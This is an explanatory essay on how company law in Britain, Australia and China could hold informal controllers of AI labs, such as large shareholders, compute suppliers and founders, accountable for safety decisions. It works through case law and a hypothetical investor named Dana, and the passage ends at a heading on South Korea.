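# Holding people who informally control AI labs accountable for safety decisions

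## What does it mean to control an AI lab without holding office in it?

A frontier AI lab, one that builds the most capable models, is a company or part of one, and company law assigns its decisions to people in particular posts. But a large shareholder, a supplier of computing power, a founder without a post, a trustee or a government may be able to decide how the lab trains, tests or releases a model. An *informal controller* is a person or organization that can determine a company's decisions without holding the office that formally makes them. Company law, regulation, tort law and criminal law can all impose duties on informal controllers, mostly through rules much older than AI. It is harder to say whether those rules could make responsibility for a dangerous model follow actual control of the lab.

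### Companies, directors and duties

A company is a legal person, separate from the people who own and run it. It signs the contracts, owns the model and pays when it loses a lawsuit. Shareholders usually have a claim on profits and a vote. They elect directors and approve a few large matters such as mergers, but they do not ordinarily vote on week-to-week decisions, and they normally stand to lose only what they paid for their shares. The directors form the board, which has formal authority over the company's affairs. Boards meet only occasionally, so they leave daily management to officers, led by the chief executive. The same person can be a shareholder, a director and an officer.

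Directors and officers owe the company *fiduciary duties*, which are legal duties to act loyally and carefully for another. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves properly before deciding. American courts apply it leniently. In Delaware, where most large American companies are registered, judges will generally not second-guess a decision that directors with no personal stake made in good faith and on reasonable information, even if it turned out badly. The duty of loyalty is stricter. It requires good faith and forbids directors and officers to use their position to benefit themselves at the company's expense. A director who also owns a chip supplier and pushes the company into an overpriced contract with it can breach the duty of loyalty even if he read the contract carefully.

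Anthropic and OpenAI are both Delaware public benefit corporations, a legal form that changes what their directors must weigh. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its stated public purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

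Directors owe their fiduciary duties to the company, so the company, or shareholders suing on its behalf, can sue over a breach, and the damages usually go to the company. A stranger whom the model injures generally cannot sue for that breach. By contrast, a legislature creates a regulatory duty to protect the public, a public authority enforces it, and shareholders cannot waive it. California's SB 53, a frontier AI law in effect since January 2026, imposes duties of this kind. However, Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* points out that the act requires disclosure but does not empower anyone to halt a release. A regulatory duty also binds only the people or firms that the statute covers, so it may not bind the person giving the orders.

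### The decisions at stake

A *safety decision* is a choice about training, testing, internal use, release, security or incident reporting that changes the risk of serious harm from an AI model. *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* (2026), a set of slides from a Hamburg law conference, argues that the most consequential choices about AI are safety decisions and that companies make them internally while governments mostly observe.

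The most visible safety decision is whether to release a model. In spring 2026, Anthropic gave only a handful of critical-infrastructure providers access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. Just Security complained that no government could have stopped Anthropic from releasing it widely. The form of a release also matters. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, published the weights of a model (the numbers it learned in training) in January 2025, and nobody can recall weights once other people have copied them.

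Before releasing a model, a lab decides which dangerous abilities to test for, how long to test, and what result would stop the launch. The plaintiffs in *Raine v. OpenAI*, a lawsuit filed in August 2025, allege that OpenAI overrode its safety team's request for more time for adversarial testing because it wanted to launch before a competitor. An outsider who cared only about speed would want that decision, and could get it without working on the model.

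Training decisions come earlier still, and include whether to start a run at all and what data to leave out. Decisions about internal use are easier to miss. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. They expect the most advanced systems to be used inside the lab first, and perhaps only there, for work that includes AI research. If that is right, a person who can decide what a lab does with an unreleased model controls much of the risk, and the public may never learn of the decision.

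Security covers who can access or steal a model. Just Security cites reports that unauthorised users gained access to Mythos despite its restricted release. Incident reporting covers whom the lab tells, and when. The Hamburg slides describe a case at OpenAI, whose system flagged an account in June 2025 for planning gun violence. A safety team urged management to notify the authorities, but management judged that the case fell short of the company's threshold and closed the account instead. The account's owner went on to carry out the Tumbler Ridge shooting in February 2026.

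### How an outsider steers a lab

Shareholder votes are the most obvious means of control, but share counts can mislead because the person casting the votes may not own the shares. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes two irrevocable proxies under which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, casts the votes of charitable shareholders. The power to appoint directors can matter more than shares or votes, because someone who can replace directors rarely needs to instruct them. By mid-2026 figures, Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation about 26%, but *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (Pritchard, 2026) notes that only the Foundation appoints the board.

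Funders influence a lab less directly. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, and that the chipmaker Broadcom has committed $42 billion in notes that cover the rent on chips. The notes normally carry 9% interest, but the rate is 13% if Anthropic draws on them during what the agreement calls a breach period. These terms don't dictate when Anthropic releases a model, but a lab that must reach a revenue figure to unlock funding has a reason to ship sooner. Anthropic blacked out the targets in its public filing, so outside readers cannot judge how strong that reason is.

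The clearest recent example of informal control involves computing power. SpaceX, the rocket company run by Elon Musk, bought his AI lab xAI in February 2026 and then rented data-centre capacity to Anthropic, a competitor of xAI. Musk wrote that he had agreed after spending time with Anthropic's senior staff, and that SpaceX would "reserve the right to reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. The software developer Simon Willison observed that Musk would presumably decide what counted as harm. The formal press release contained no such clause, according to Fortune (2026).

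Musk may not need to hold office at Anthropic to control it. According to the company filings compared in *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), Anthropic agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on computing capacity from SpaceX over terms running into 2029, or about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. Either side may cancel for any reason on 90 days' notice once initial periods end in January and March 2027. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya argued in November that if capacity grew scarce, SpaceX could use this exit to demand two or three times the price, and Anthropic would have almost no choice but to accept. Musk replied, as reported in *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (IT之家, 2026), that the clause also puts SpaceX at risk, because it loses revenue if computing becomes cheap and plentiful.

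The SpaceX deal appears to put serious pressure on Anthropic without giving Musk command of it. SpaceX told the US securities regulator that it could easily move the capacity to other customers because frontier computing is in short supply. That shortage would also make it hard for Anthropic to find a replacement. But the deal is at most about 15% of Anthropic's total computing commitments, which *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts at roughly $800 billion. SpaceX also depends on the deal, since a customer that Bloomberg has identified as Anthropic supplied 34.5% of its third-quarter revenue. No source shows that Musk has used this leverage to change a safety decision. The threat to reclaim the capacity also favors caution, which means informal control can delay a model's release as well as hasten it.

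A financing or shareholder agreement may give an outsider a veto, a right to advance notice or a say over certain transactions, and these rights can be nearly invisible to the public. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) found that an earlier version of Anthropic's charter required either 61% of the directors or one investor-elected director to approve matters listed in a secret agreement, so nobody outside could tell whether those matters included a safety decision.

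Loyal staff are another source of power. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, more than 700 employees threatened to quit, and Microsoft offered to hire them. Altman held no office at OpenAI at the time, but the directors could not keep him out, and he returned within days to a company with a restructured board.

States can also influence a lab by asking for concessions in return for approvals that have little to do with any particular model. OpenAI, for example, completed its conversion to a public benefit corporation in October 2025 only after about a year of negotiation with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could delay a restructuring worth billions of dollars.

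### Office in the lab, in its parent, or nowhere

Chief executives such as Altman and Amodei, however dominant, are not informal controllers, because they hold office in their labs and already owe them duties of care and loyalty. Those duties may be hard to enforce, but it is clear who owes them.

People who hold office in a parent company that owns the lab are in a less settled position. They owe duties to the parent. If the lab is a separate company, it has its own directors or managers, and a seat on the parent's board does not by itself create duties to the lab. Yet the parent can usually replace the lab's management, so the parent's chief executive may be able to decide what the lab does just by stating a preference.

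Others hold no office in either company, such as outside investors, suppliers and departed founders. A person's relationship to each lab has to be checked separately, because it can differ from one lab to another. Musk, for example, is chief executive of the company that owns xAI's successor, SpaceXAI, but has no post at Anthropic, which rents his company's computers.

### Who holds power at six labs

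Anthropic divides power more elaborately than any other large lab. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, elects four of the seven directors. A single special share carries 50.1% of the vote for the other three. Seven co-founders hold that share through a company called Founder LLC, and Wise (2026), in *Anthropic IPO Live*, concludes that any four of them can direct it. The claim in Wise's headline that seven people control the company's voting power is true of general stockholder votes but not of the trust's four board seats.

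The trust's majority also has limits. Fortune (2026) reported in June that a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust. Mowshowitz, reading the October filing, concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Strategic business partners mostly hold shares without votes, and Amazon has capped its stake at 12%. Anthropic (2026) priced its public offering on November 18, so ordinary investors now have votes too, though not enough to outvote the founders.

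At OpenAI, the Foundation still controls the commercial company, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) confirmed in December. Altman runs the company day to day. Microsoft has a slightly larger stake than the Foundation but no equivalent power over the board, so any influence it has comes through money, contracts and its importance to the business.

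Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company, whose board and officers have final authority over the lab. In 2025 Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together still held just over half of its votes and sat on its board without executive posts. They therefore had great power over the lab, though their formal office was in its parent company.

**Meta** develops its models inside the main company. Mark Zuckerberg's control is formal: he is chief executive and has long held a majority of the votes through shares that carry ten votes each. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, counts this arrangement among those that Anthropic's draws on.

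SpaceXAI is part of SpaceX, a Texas company. SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists Musk as chief executive. Reuters reported in *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, published by The Jerusalem Post, that SpaceX's public offering concentrated power in Musk's hands, in contrast with Anthropic's group of seven.

**DeepSeek** is the hardest to describe with confidence. The lab grew out of High-Flyer, the hedge fund of its founder, Liang Wenfeng. In early 2025 Liang ran the lab and controlled a large majority of its shares. Those facts are nearly two years old, and they are little help in judging how far Chinese officials can influence a release, which may matter more to an outsider trying to work out who controls the lab.

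### Dana

In a hypothetical case, Dana holds 20% of the votes in an AI lab and owns the firm that supplies most of its computing power, under a contract she can suspend. She is not a director, an officer or an employee. For two years, management has followed her advice on when to release models. Then she tells management to release a new model before the lab has finished testing whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. Management releases the model, and people are harmed.

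None of the six labs has an outsider known to fit this description. The closest case is SpaceX's contract with Anthropic, but SpaceX must give 90 days' notice to cancel and supplies a much smaller share of Anthropic's computing. Dana has a supplier's leverage, a large block of votes and a record of getting her way.

Whether Dana controlled the lab is arguable. Her 20% would not ordinarily let her elect a board alone. Management's two years of agreement with her might mean that it had stopped deciding for itself, or only that her advice was good. She never openly threatened to suspend the contract, though management knew that she could. The directors and officers owed the lab duties of care and loyalty when it released the model. Dana was a shareholder and a supplier, and neither role alone would ordinarily make her a fiduciary of the lab.

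## When do British and Australian courts treat an outsider as a director?

Dana has no seat on the lab's board, but in Britain and Australia she may still owe a director's duties. Both countries use *functional tests*, which look at what a person does or can do, regardless of title. The tests mostly apply to companies formed under British or Australian law, so they would not ordinarily govern Anthropic or OpenAI. This example therefore assumes that Dana's lab is an English company.

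### The British definitions

Under section 250 of the *Companies Act 2006*, a director includes "any person occupying the position of director, by whatever name called". Courts read this to cover a *de facto director*, someone who acts as a director without a valid appointment. Section 251 defines a *shadow director* as someone whose "directions or instructions" the company's directors are accustomed to follow. In writing on the duties of shadow directors, Witney traces this wording to a 1917 act on directors' particulars, which did not yet use the term "shadow director".

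Mr Justice Millett distinguished de facto directors from shadow directors in *Re Hydrodam (Corby) Ltd* (1994), which concerned a failed subsidiary of Eagle Trust. The subsidiary's liquidator, who was winding it up for its creditors, sued 14 defendants, including two of Eagle Trust's directors, for letting it trade while insolvent. Millett described a de facto director as someone who claims to be a director, and a shadow director as someone who claims not to be one and "lurks in the shadows" behind others. He struck out the claims against the two men because the liquidator had no evidence that either had acted as a director of the subsidiary.

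Later judges loosened these descriptions, as the UK Supreme Court's *Holland v The Commissioners for Her Majesty's Revenue and Customs* (2010) records. A person can be a de facto director without using the title, and can be a shadow director at the same time. A shadow director does not have to act in secret. Lord Walker gave the example of a group's chief executive who openly gives directions to the board of a subsidiary. It would therefore not help Dana to point out that everyone at the lab knew about her advice.

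### Acting as a director

*Holland* shows how hard it can be to prove that someone was a de facto director. Michael Holland and his wife set up 42 companies that employed contractors and paid them partly in dividends. The only director of all 42 was another of the couple's companies, which Holland ran. He decided that the 42 should keep paying dividends without setting money aside for a higher rate of tax. They collapsed owing about £3.5 million in tax, and the tax authority asked the courts to make Holland contribute as a de facto director.

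The UK Supreme Court refused, by three votes to two, to treat Holland as a director of the 42 companies. He had taken every important decision, but the majority attributed his acts solely to his post as a director of the company that served as their director. Lord Hope thought it would create far too much uncertainty to ask whether someone was a company's guiding spirit or had real influence over it. Lord Collins asked whether Holland was part of the companies' governing structure and had assumed a role that carried a director's fiduciary duties, and concluded that he had not. Lord Walker, dissenting, called Holland's reliance on his separate post "the most arid formalism" and feared that the decision would help cautious people to shelter behind artificial structures. British companies must now have at least one human director, which makes it harder to avoid a director's duties this way,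 but still possible, because that person can be someone who follows another's instructions.

*Smithton v Naggar* is closer to Dana's situation. Guy Naggar chaired a company that held just over half the votes in a joint venture, Hobart, whose managers held the rest. He also had connections to several of Hobart's major clients. Hobart made losses and sued him, arguing that he had been a de facto director. The trial judge asked which "hat" Naggar was wearing when he intervened, as Walker Morris (2014) put it, and decided that he had not been a director. The Court of Appeal agreed, according to vLex's *Appeal Court Guidance On De Facto Directors*. Lady Justice Arden added that consulting someone about a board decision, or seeking his approval, does not generally make him a director, because he does not make the decision.

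Judges have no single test for these cases. They have considered whether the company presented the person as a director, whether he had proper information such as management accounts, and whether he had to make major decisions. In one of the cases the UK Supreme Court reviewed, a deputy judge said a defendant deserves the benefit of the doubt if his acts could equally be those of a shareholder or consultant.

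Dana is probably not a de facto director. She had no title, and her calls to management look like those of a shareholder or supplier looking after her interests. Naggar won even though his company had more than half the votes, and Dana has only a fifth. The answer could be different if the lab had regularly sent her its test results, given her a place on the committee that approves releases, and waited for her vote before launching anything.

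### Directing the directors

The shadow-director test fits Dana better, since she can meet it without acting as one of the directors. The leading case is *Secretary of State for Trade and Industry v Deverell* (2000), where the government sought to disqualify two men from acting as company directors. In the Court of Appeal, Lord Justice Morritt said that the law aims to identify people, other than professional advisers, with "real influence in the corporate affairs of the company". Lord Hope later refused to use a similar test for de facto directors.

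Morritt's reading is broad enough to matter to Dana. A court decides objectively whether a communication was a direction, so it does not matter much that she and the lab called it advice. Ordinary advice can count, because advice and instructions both guide the person who receives them. Nobody needs to show that the directors stopped thinking for themselves. She can be a shadow director even if they considered each of her directions carefully, as long as they were accustomed to act on them. It would not help her that they made independent decisions when she offered no view.

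The influence can also cover just part of the company's business, though CMS's *Shadow directors*, a law firm's note on the case, interprets Morritt as meaning that it must reach the company's core activities. Maitland Chambers' *Re Mea Corporation Ltd* summarizes a 2006 disqualification case in which the defendants had controlled how three companies used their trading income and which trade creditors they paid. The judge considered that area critical enough to make them directors or shadow directors.

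But the statutory definition refers to the *directors*, and Dana gave her advice to management. In *Lord v Sinai Securities Ltd and others* (2004), Mr Justice Hart required proof that all the directors, or at least a consistent majority, had been accustomed to follow the alleged shadow director. The case against Dana may be weakest here, because many safety decisions never come to a board vote. If the lab's chief executive sits on a board of seven and approves releases alone, Dana could dictate every launch for two years without directing a majority of the board. A claimant would have to show that the board approved the releases, or that most of its members knew whose wishes they were carrying out and went along with them.

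The "accustomed" requirement is also hard to meet, because following one instruction does not establish a habit. If a lab launches only two or three major models in two years, a court has few occasions from which to infer one. Dana's final instruction, to release before the testing was finished, caused the harm, but the claimant would need her earlier advice to prove that she was already a shadow director when she gave that instruction.

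### Advisers, regulators and ministers

The *Companies Act 2006* exempts some people whose advice or instructions directors often follow. A lawyer or accountant does not become a shadow director merely because the board acts on her professional advice. The same is true of someone who gives instructions, even binding ones, while exercising a function under legislation. A regulator that used a statutory power to stop a release would therefore not become the lab's shadow director.

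In 2015, Parliament added a narrower exemption for ministers. It covers "guidance or advice" that a Minister of the Crown gives as a minister, but not instructions or directions, which the exemption for statutory functions also covers. A British minister who advises a lab to hold back a model is therefore protected, but one who repeatedly gives a lab's board orders without any statutory power may not be if the directors habitually obey. Foreign officials are not Ministers of the Crown and could not use the exemption, although a claim against them would face other obstacles, such as the immunity of foreign states.

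Dana could not easily use any of these exemptions. She holds no public function, and because her business is supplying computing power, telling a lab to launch before its biological tests are complete would hardly count as professional advice.

### What a shadow director owes

A de facto director has assumed the role and so owes the company a director's duties. Judges have found it harder to decide what duties shadow directors owe. In *Ultraframe v Fielding* (2005), Mr Justice Lewison held that influence over a board does not usually create fiduciary duties by itself, because a typical shadow director neither handles the company's assets nor undertakes to look after its interests.

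Mr Justice Newey thought this understated the duties. In *Vivendi v Richards* (2013), he reasoned that someone who gives directions on which the board habitually acts has taken on responsibility for those directions. Such a person will typically owe the company a duty of good faith, at least when giving them, but does not have to put the company's interests before his own in everything else he does.

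In 2015 Parliament amended section 170(5) of the Companies Act, which had left the matter to judge-made rules. The section now applies directors' general duties to shadow directors "where and to the extent that they are capable of so applying". A court therefore starts from the full set of duties and asks which cannot apply, which is nearer to Newey's approach than to Lewison's. The section does not specify which duties those are. The duty to use reasonable care seems easy to apply to a shadow director's instructions. The duty to follow the company's constitution and use powers only for their proper purposes is harder to apply, because the constitution gives a shadow director no powers.

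If Dana is a shadow director, she probably has to act in good faith towards the lab and with reasonable care when she tells it to release a model. She can still bargain hard over the price of her computing power.

Under section 251(3), a parent company does not owe a shadow director's general duties to a subsidiary merely because the subsidiary's directors follow its instructions. Millett had already said in *Hydrodam* that when a parent's directors give instructions collectively, as its board, the parent is the shadow director and they are not. As a result, neither the parent nor its directors may owe those duties. For example, Google DeepMind's original business is an English company, DeepMind Technologies. If Alphabet's board directed that company to release a model, the board's members would not be shadow directors because they had acted for Alphabet, and Alphabet would not owe the general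 duties because it is the parent. A founder who bypassed Alphabet's board and personally gave orders to the subsidiary's directors would have less protection, since section 251(3) covers only companies and similar bodies.

### Australia's wider net

If Dana's lab were an Australian company, the definition of a director in Australia's Corporations Act 2001 would apply. That definition was in section 9 when the courts decided the cases below. It includes anyone who acts as a director without a valid appointment. It also includes anyone whose "instructions or wishes" the directors are accustomed to follow, as Bright Law's *Could a lender become a shadow director of a debtor?* explains. "Wishes" is broader than the British wording, and might cover an investor who never gives orders but makes sure everyone knows what she wants.

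The Australian exemption for advisers is also wider. Mondaq's *Spotlight on the Shadows* notes that it can cover people who advise a company in the course of a business relationship. That could help a cloud supplier that recommends a training schedule to suit its chips. Dana would find it harder to argue that choosing a launch date and cutting short the tests before it were part of supplying computers.

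Australian law also imposes duties of care and good faith on *officers*, a category that includes people with no formal post. Mondaq's *Defining an officer under the Corporations Act 2001* discusses the definition, which can include people who take part in decisions affecting the whole or a substantial part of the business, or who have the capacity to significantly affect the company's financial standing. Australia's work-safety law uses this definition for a separate duty.

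The High Court of Australia's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v King* (2020) tested the part about financial standing. Michael King was chief executive of MFS Ltd, the parent company of a financial group. One of its subsidiaries managed an investment fund and had access to a A$200 million loan that could be used only for that fund. In November 2007 King and other senior staff arranged to draw A$150 million of the loan. A$130 million of that went to the group's treasury company, which used most of it to pay another company's debt. The fund received no promise of repayment. King had left the subsidiary's board nine months earlier and argued that he could not be its officer because he held no office in it.

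All the judges rejected that argument. King had acted as "overall boss" of the group and assumed overall responsibility for the subsidiary, which was enough to show he could significantly affect its finances. The High Court of Australia recounts that the company regulator, which brought the case, also argued that King's deputy, who did sit on the subsidiary's board, reported to him and customarily followed his instructions. Like Holland, King ran a company from a post in a related one. King was liable and Holland was not largely because the statutes differ. The British judges were deciding whether Holland had become a director, while the Australian judges, applying the statutory definition of an officer, only had to decide what King was able to do.

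Read literally, that definition would cover almost anyone with money at stake. King's lawyers warned the High Court of Australia that it could include bankers, outside advisers and perhaps regulators. The judges replied that an officer must be an officer *of the corporation*. Maddocks' *Are you liable for breaches as an 'officer' of a corporation?* explains that this limits the term to people actually engaged in managing the corporation's affairs or property. An adviser whose advice could determine whether a company succeeds or fails is not an officer for that reason alone, because the client decides whether to take the advice. Although the court's remarks do not bind later courts, Cornwell and Brock (2020), in *Officer without office*, thought them important for bankers and other third parties.

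Dana can certainly affect the lab's finances, since she could suspend its computing power, but having that power as a supplier does not in itself amount to managing the lab. Her part in the release decisions puts her at greater legal risk. Launching a major model plausibly affects a substantial part of the lab's business, and this part of the definition does not require a majority of the board to have obeyed her, or even known about her. A claimant would still have to prove that she helped make the decision and did not just offer a view that management was free to reject. That is easier to argue about the final release, when she *told* management what to do, than about the two years of advice.

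### Apple and the retailers

Many of the outsiders with power over AI labs are suppliers and lenders, and Australian judges have considered a case in which a company depended on one. In July 2000 six retailers of Apple products merged to form Buzzle Operations. William Fry's *Shadow Directors* (2012) describes Apple as heavily involved, advising on the merger's structure and the new company's financial systems. It also supplied stock on credit and took a charge over Buzzle's assets, which allowed it to claim them if Buzzle did not pay. By November Buzzle was insolvent. Its liquidator later sued Apple and Apple's finance director, arguing that both had become shadow directors.

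The liquidator lost at trial in 2010 and on appeal in 2011. According to Mondaq's *Not buzzing at shadows*, the trial judge reasoned that directors who comply with an outsider's wishes because they decide it is best for their company have made the decision themselves. An outsider does not become a shadow director merely by threatening to enforce a security or attaching conditions to a consent. Bright Law's *Buzzle shadow director appeal dismissed* lists the appeal judges' propositions, including that a bank with a genuine interest of its own as a creditor does not become a shadow director just because the board tends to take its advice to avoid its "wrath". The outsider must have the potential to control the company, and there must be "something more", meaning evidence that it used that power.

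This rule protects most of the ways outsiders put pressure on AI labs. If Anthropic were an Australian company, SpaceX could refuse to renew its computing contract, demand a higher price or insist on payment in advance, and Anthropic's directors could give in because they had no better option. None of that alone would make SpaceX a shadow director, and Google's revenue targets would not make Google one either. The judges had good reason for this, because lenders would be slower to lend to companies in trouble if they took on directors' duties whenever they set strict terms. But it also means that company law is least likely to recognize control in the most common forms of outside pressure on AI labs.

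*Buzzle* is hard to reconcile with *Deverell*. In *Deverell*, Morritt thought that directors could consider an instruction carefully and still be following a shadow director, whereas the Australian trial judge in *Buzzle* treated a considered decision as the directors' own. The difference may partly reflect what the outsiders wanted. Apple was bargaining over its own stock and credit. Dana can rely on *Buzzle* for the terms on which she supplies computing power, but a demand about when to release a model has little to do with those terms. For that, she would have to argue that she was protecting her 20% stake, which is a genuine interest of her own. A court might accept that argument, and to treat her as a director it would then need evidence that she had gone beyond protecting her investment and taken over the decision.

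### The evidence, and releases alone

Most of that evidence would be in the lab's own records. Under *Deverell* a claimant can often succeed by proving what Dana said and what happened next, so the claimant would look first for her messages to management. The most useful would be about releases where management initially disagreed with her. If the safety team wanted another month, Dana said no, and the lab released the model that week, her advice probably decided the matter. If she and management had agreed every time, the messages would prove little.

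The board's minutes would support Dana, especially in Australia, if they recorded a discussion of the unfinished biological tests and reasons for going ahead. It would hurt her if they recorded only that she wanted the release, or if the board had never discussed it. A court would also want to know whether anyone mentioned the computing contract. Under *Buzzle*, Dana's power to suspend the contract is not enough on its own to make her a director. An email in which the chief executive tells colleagues that they can't risk upsetting her would be much stronger evidence.

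The analysis so far assumes that the lab followed Dana only on releases. If it had also followed her on hiring, budgets and research, it would be much easier to prove that the lab habitually obeyed her, and harder to explain her influence as the concern of a shareholder or supplier. She would also look more like part of the governing structure, which could revive the claim that she was a de facto director.

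Controlling an AI lab's releases can still be enough to make someone a director, even without control over the rest of its business. Vistra's *The Deverell case* reports that an Australian judge, Justice Finn, asked in an earlier case where effective decision-making lay "for some or all purposes". Under *Deverell*, influence over part of a company's affairs can likewise be enough. It could be argued that releases are as central to an AI lab as paying creditors was to the companies in *Re Mea*, because they bring in much of the lab's revenue and create much of its risk. But *Re Mea*, *Holland*, *King* and *Buzzle* were all about money, so a court would have to extend their reasoning to a decision about safety.

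Dana's duties would also depend on how widely the lab followed her directions. On Newey's reasoning in *Vivendi*, a shadow director's duty of good faith applies to the directions she gives. If the lab followed Dana only on releases, she would owe it duties over releases but could ignore its interests in other matters. Her duty would still cover the instruction to launch before the biological tests were finished.

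## How do China, South Korea and Germany hold a company's actual controller responsible?

A British shadow director is someone whose directions a board is accustomed to following, so a claimant has to prove that the board habitually did so. China, South Korea and Germany each have a rule under which a person can be liable for a single harmful instruction, even if they hold no office in the company.

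### China's two articles

The *Company Law of the People's Republic of China* (Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, 2023), in force since July 2024, defines an *actual controller* as anyone who can control a company in practice through an investment, a contract or some other arrangement. This definition can include shareholders, whom the previous version of the law excluded. A *controlling shareholder* holds more than half of the company's capital or has enough votes to materially influence shareholders' resolutions.

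Under Article 180, directors and senior executives owe the company duties of loyalty and diligence. Diligence means the reasonable care of a manager acting in the company's best interests. A controlling shareholder or actual controller who is not a director but "actually executes the affairs of the company" owes the same duties.

Article 192 applies when a controller instructs a director or senior executive to do something that damages the interests of the company or its shareholders. The controller and the person instructed are both liable, and a claimant can recover the full loss from either. According to *隐形决策者的法律边界* (刘 and 高, 2025), a note for the law firm Han Kun, a controller who only gives instructions owes the company no general duty of loyalty or diligence, and is liable only for the harmful instructions.

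Executives who follow orders can be liable too. Chambers' *Corporate Governance 2026* (2026), a guide for practising lawyers, predicts that local managers in China will no longer be able to use orders from a foreign headquarters as a defence. Both articles can also apply to some conduct from before July 2024, because China's Supreme People's Court made them retroactive, as 王 explains in *新《公司法》下,董事履职指南*.

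### The first judgments

The judgments lawyers have reported so far are about money. In one, described by 刘 and 高, a Beijing appeal court treated a controller as a de facto director and ordered compensation for an improper deal between the company and a related business. In another, a company with a single shareholder could not pay a creditor. A person identified only as Zhao indirectly held 90% of the company and controlled its property, and a Beijing district court used Article 192 to make Zhao liable for the debt along with the shareholder. The court read the article broadly, since it mentions harm to the company and its shareholders but not to creditors. Other Chinese courts do not have to follow that reading.

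Both cases have 2024 docket numbers. Zhong Lun (2025), another law firm, reviews the new law's first year and discusses a 2025 judgment from Yunnan province that concerned a different article, on abusive controlling shareholders. A minority shareholder complained about a loan that the company had made and failed to collect. The court rejected the claim because the company's managers had discussed the loan and its shareholders had approved it, which made it the company's decision and not simply the controlling shareholder's. The Australian judges in *Buzzle* reasoned similarly, and a controller who has the company's own bodies approve each decision could use the same argument under Article 192.

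Zhong Lun also found that courts don't second-guess managers' business decisions if the managers were informed, honest and free of conflicts of interest, and that many claims fail because the company cannot prove its loss or what caused it. *Corporate Scandals and Law Reforms in China* (2026) argues that China's stock market is good at pricing shares but still does little to deter fraud by controlling shareholders.

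China's Supreme People's Court published a draft interpretation of the Company Law in September 2025 (Supreme People's Court Monitor, 2025). Part of it covers *piercing the corporate veil*, which means making shareholders pay a company's debts. Zhang explains in *The Chinese Paradigm of Piercing the Corporate Veil* that control alone is not enough under the draft. A creditor who relies on excessive control must connect it to improper transfers meant to avoid debts. Courts could also pierce the veil if shareholders put in far too little capital for the risks of the business. That ground could matter for a small lab building a dangerous model, though Zhang expects courts to use it cautiously.

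### DeepSeek

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, is almost certainly an actual controller. The lab first raised outside money in June 2026, in a round that Liang led himself. *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) described that round as securing his control. *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (IT之家, 2026) put his direct and indirect stake at 67.42% after a second round in November. If he runs the lab, he owes it duties of loyalty and diligence whether or not he sits on its board.

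The new investors would find it hard to enforce those duties. In the second round, 31 of them, including the internet company Tencent, the battery maker CATL and a fund of the state-owned operator China Mobile, put their money into a partnership that holds shares in DeepSeek. Liang owns 99% of the company that manages the partnership. In a limited liability company such as DeepSeek, any shareholder can sue on the company's behalf after asking its supervisors to act. But the shareholder is the partnership, so Liang's own company would ordinarily decide whether to sue him. Chinese partnership law lets an investor sue on the partnership's behalf if its manager fails to, but using that right to bring DeepSeek's claim would be slow and uncertain.

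A stock market listing would change this somewhat. *DeepSeek千亿融资落地* (刘, 2026) reports market talk that DeepSeek plans to apply for a Shanghai listing by the end of 2026. Shareholders of a listed company can sue on its behalf only if they have together held 1% of its shares for 180 days, and 1% of DeepSeek would cost about 6 billion yuan at the reported valuation of 615.5 billion yuan. But the securities regulator could fine an actual controller up to 10 million yuan over false disclosures, which could include a false statement about a model's safety if it mattered to investors.

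No outside investor looks like a second controller. Investors in the second round bought about 17% of DeepSeek. Tencent's share of the partnership is under a tenth, or less than 2% of the lab. State-owned investors supplied a reported 27% of the round, also through a partnership that Liang controls.

State power over DeepSeek therefore does not come mainly from shares. The Company Law gives Communist Party organisations a leading role only in state-invested companies, though other companies must let the Party organise and must support its activities. The definition of an actual controller covers "any person", with no exemption like the one for British ministers. On paper, it could include an official who privately dictated a lab's releases. But a shareholder would have to persuade a Chinese court that the official controlled the lab and that the instruction had damaged it, and such a lawsuit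 seems very unlikely.

### Dana in a Chinese lab

If Dana's lab were Chinese, the first dispute would be over whether she was an actual controller. The definition appears to let a court consider together her 20% stake, the computing contract she can suspend and the two years in which management followed her advice. She would reply that she had a say over releases but did not control the company. She might win on this point, because the statute does not specify how much of a business someone must control.

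If she lost, Article 180 would probably still not apply, because advising management is not the same as running the lab's affairs. Article 192 fits her much better. A claimant would not need to show that a majority of the board was accustomed to obeying her, which was the weakest part of the British case. Her single order to release the model early could be enough. She gave it to management, and the article covers orders to senior executives, including the company's manager, as well as directors.

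The release must also have damaged the lab or its shareholders. That is easy to show if victims sue the lab, regulators fine it or customers leave. But if none of that happens and the model sells well, nobody has a claim against Dana under Article 192, even if the model contributed to many deaths.

According to Chambers, Article 192 applies only if the executive who carried out the instruction also acted unlawfully. The executives here would struggle to defend the release as an ordinary business decision. They can hardly claim to have been well informed, because they launched the model before they knew whether it could help someone make a biological weapon.

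### South Korea: instructions and named heads

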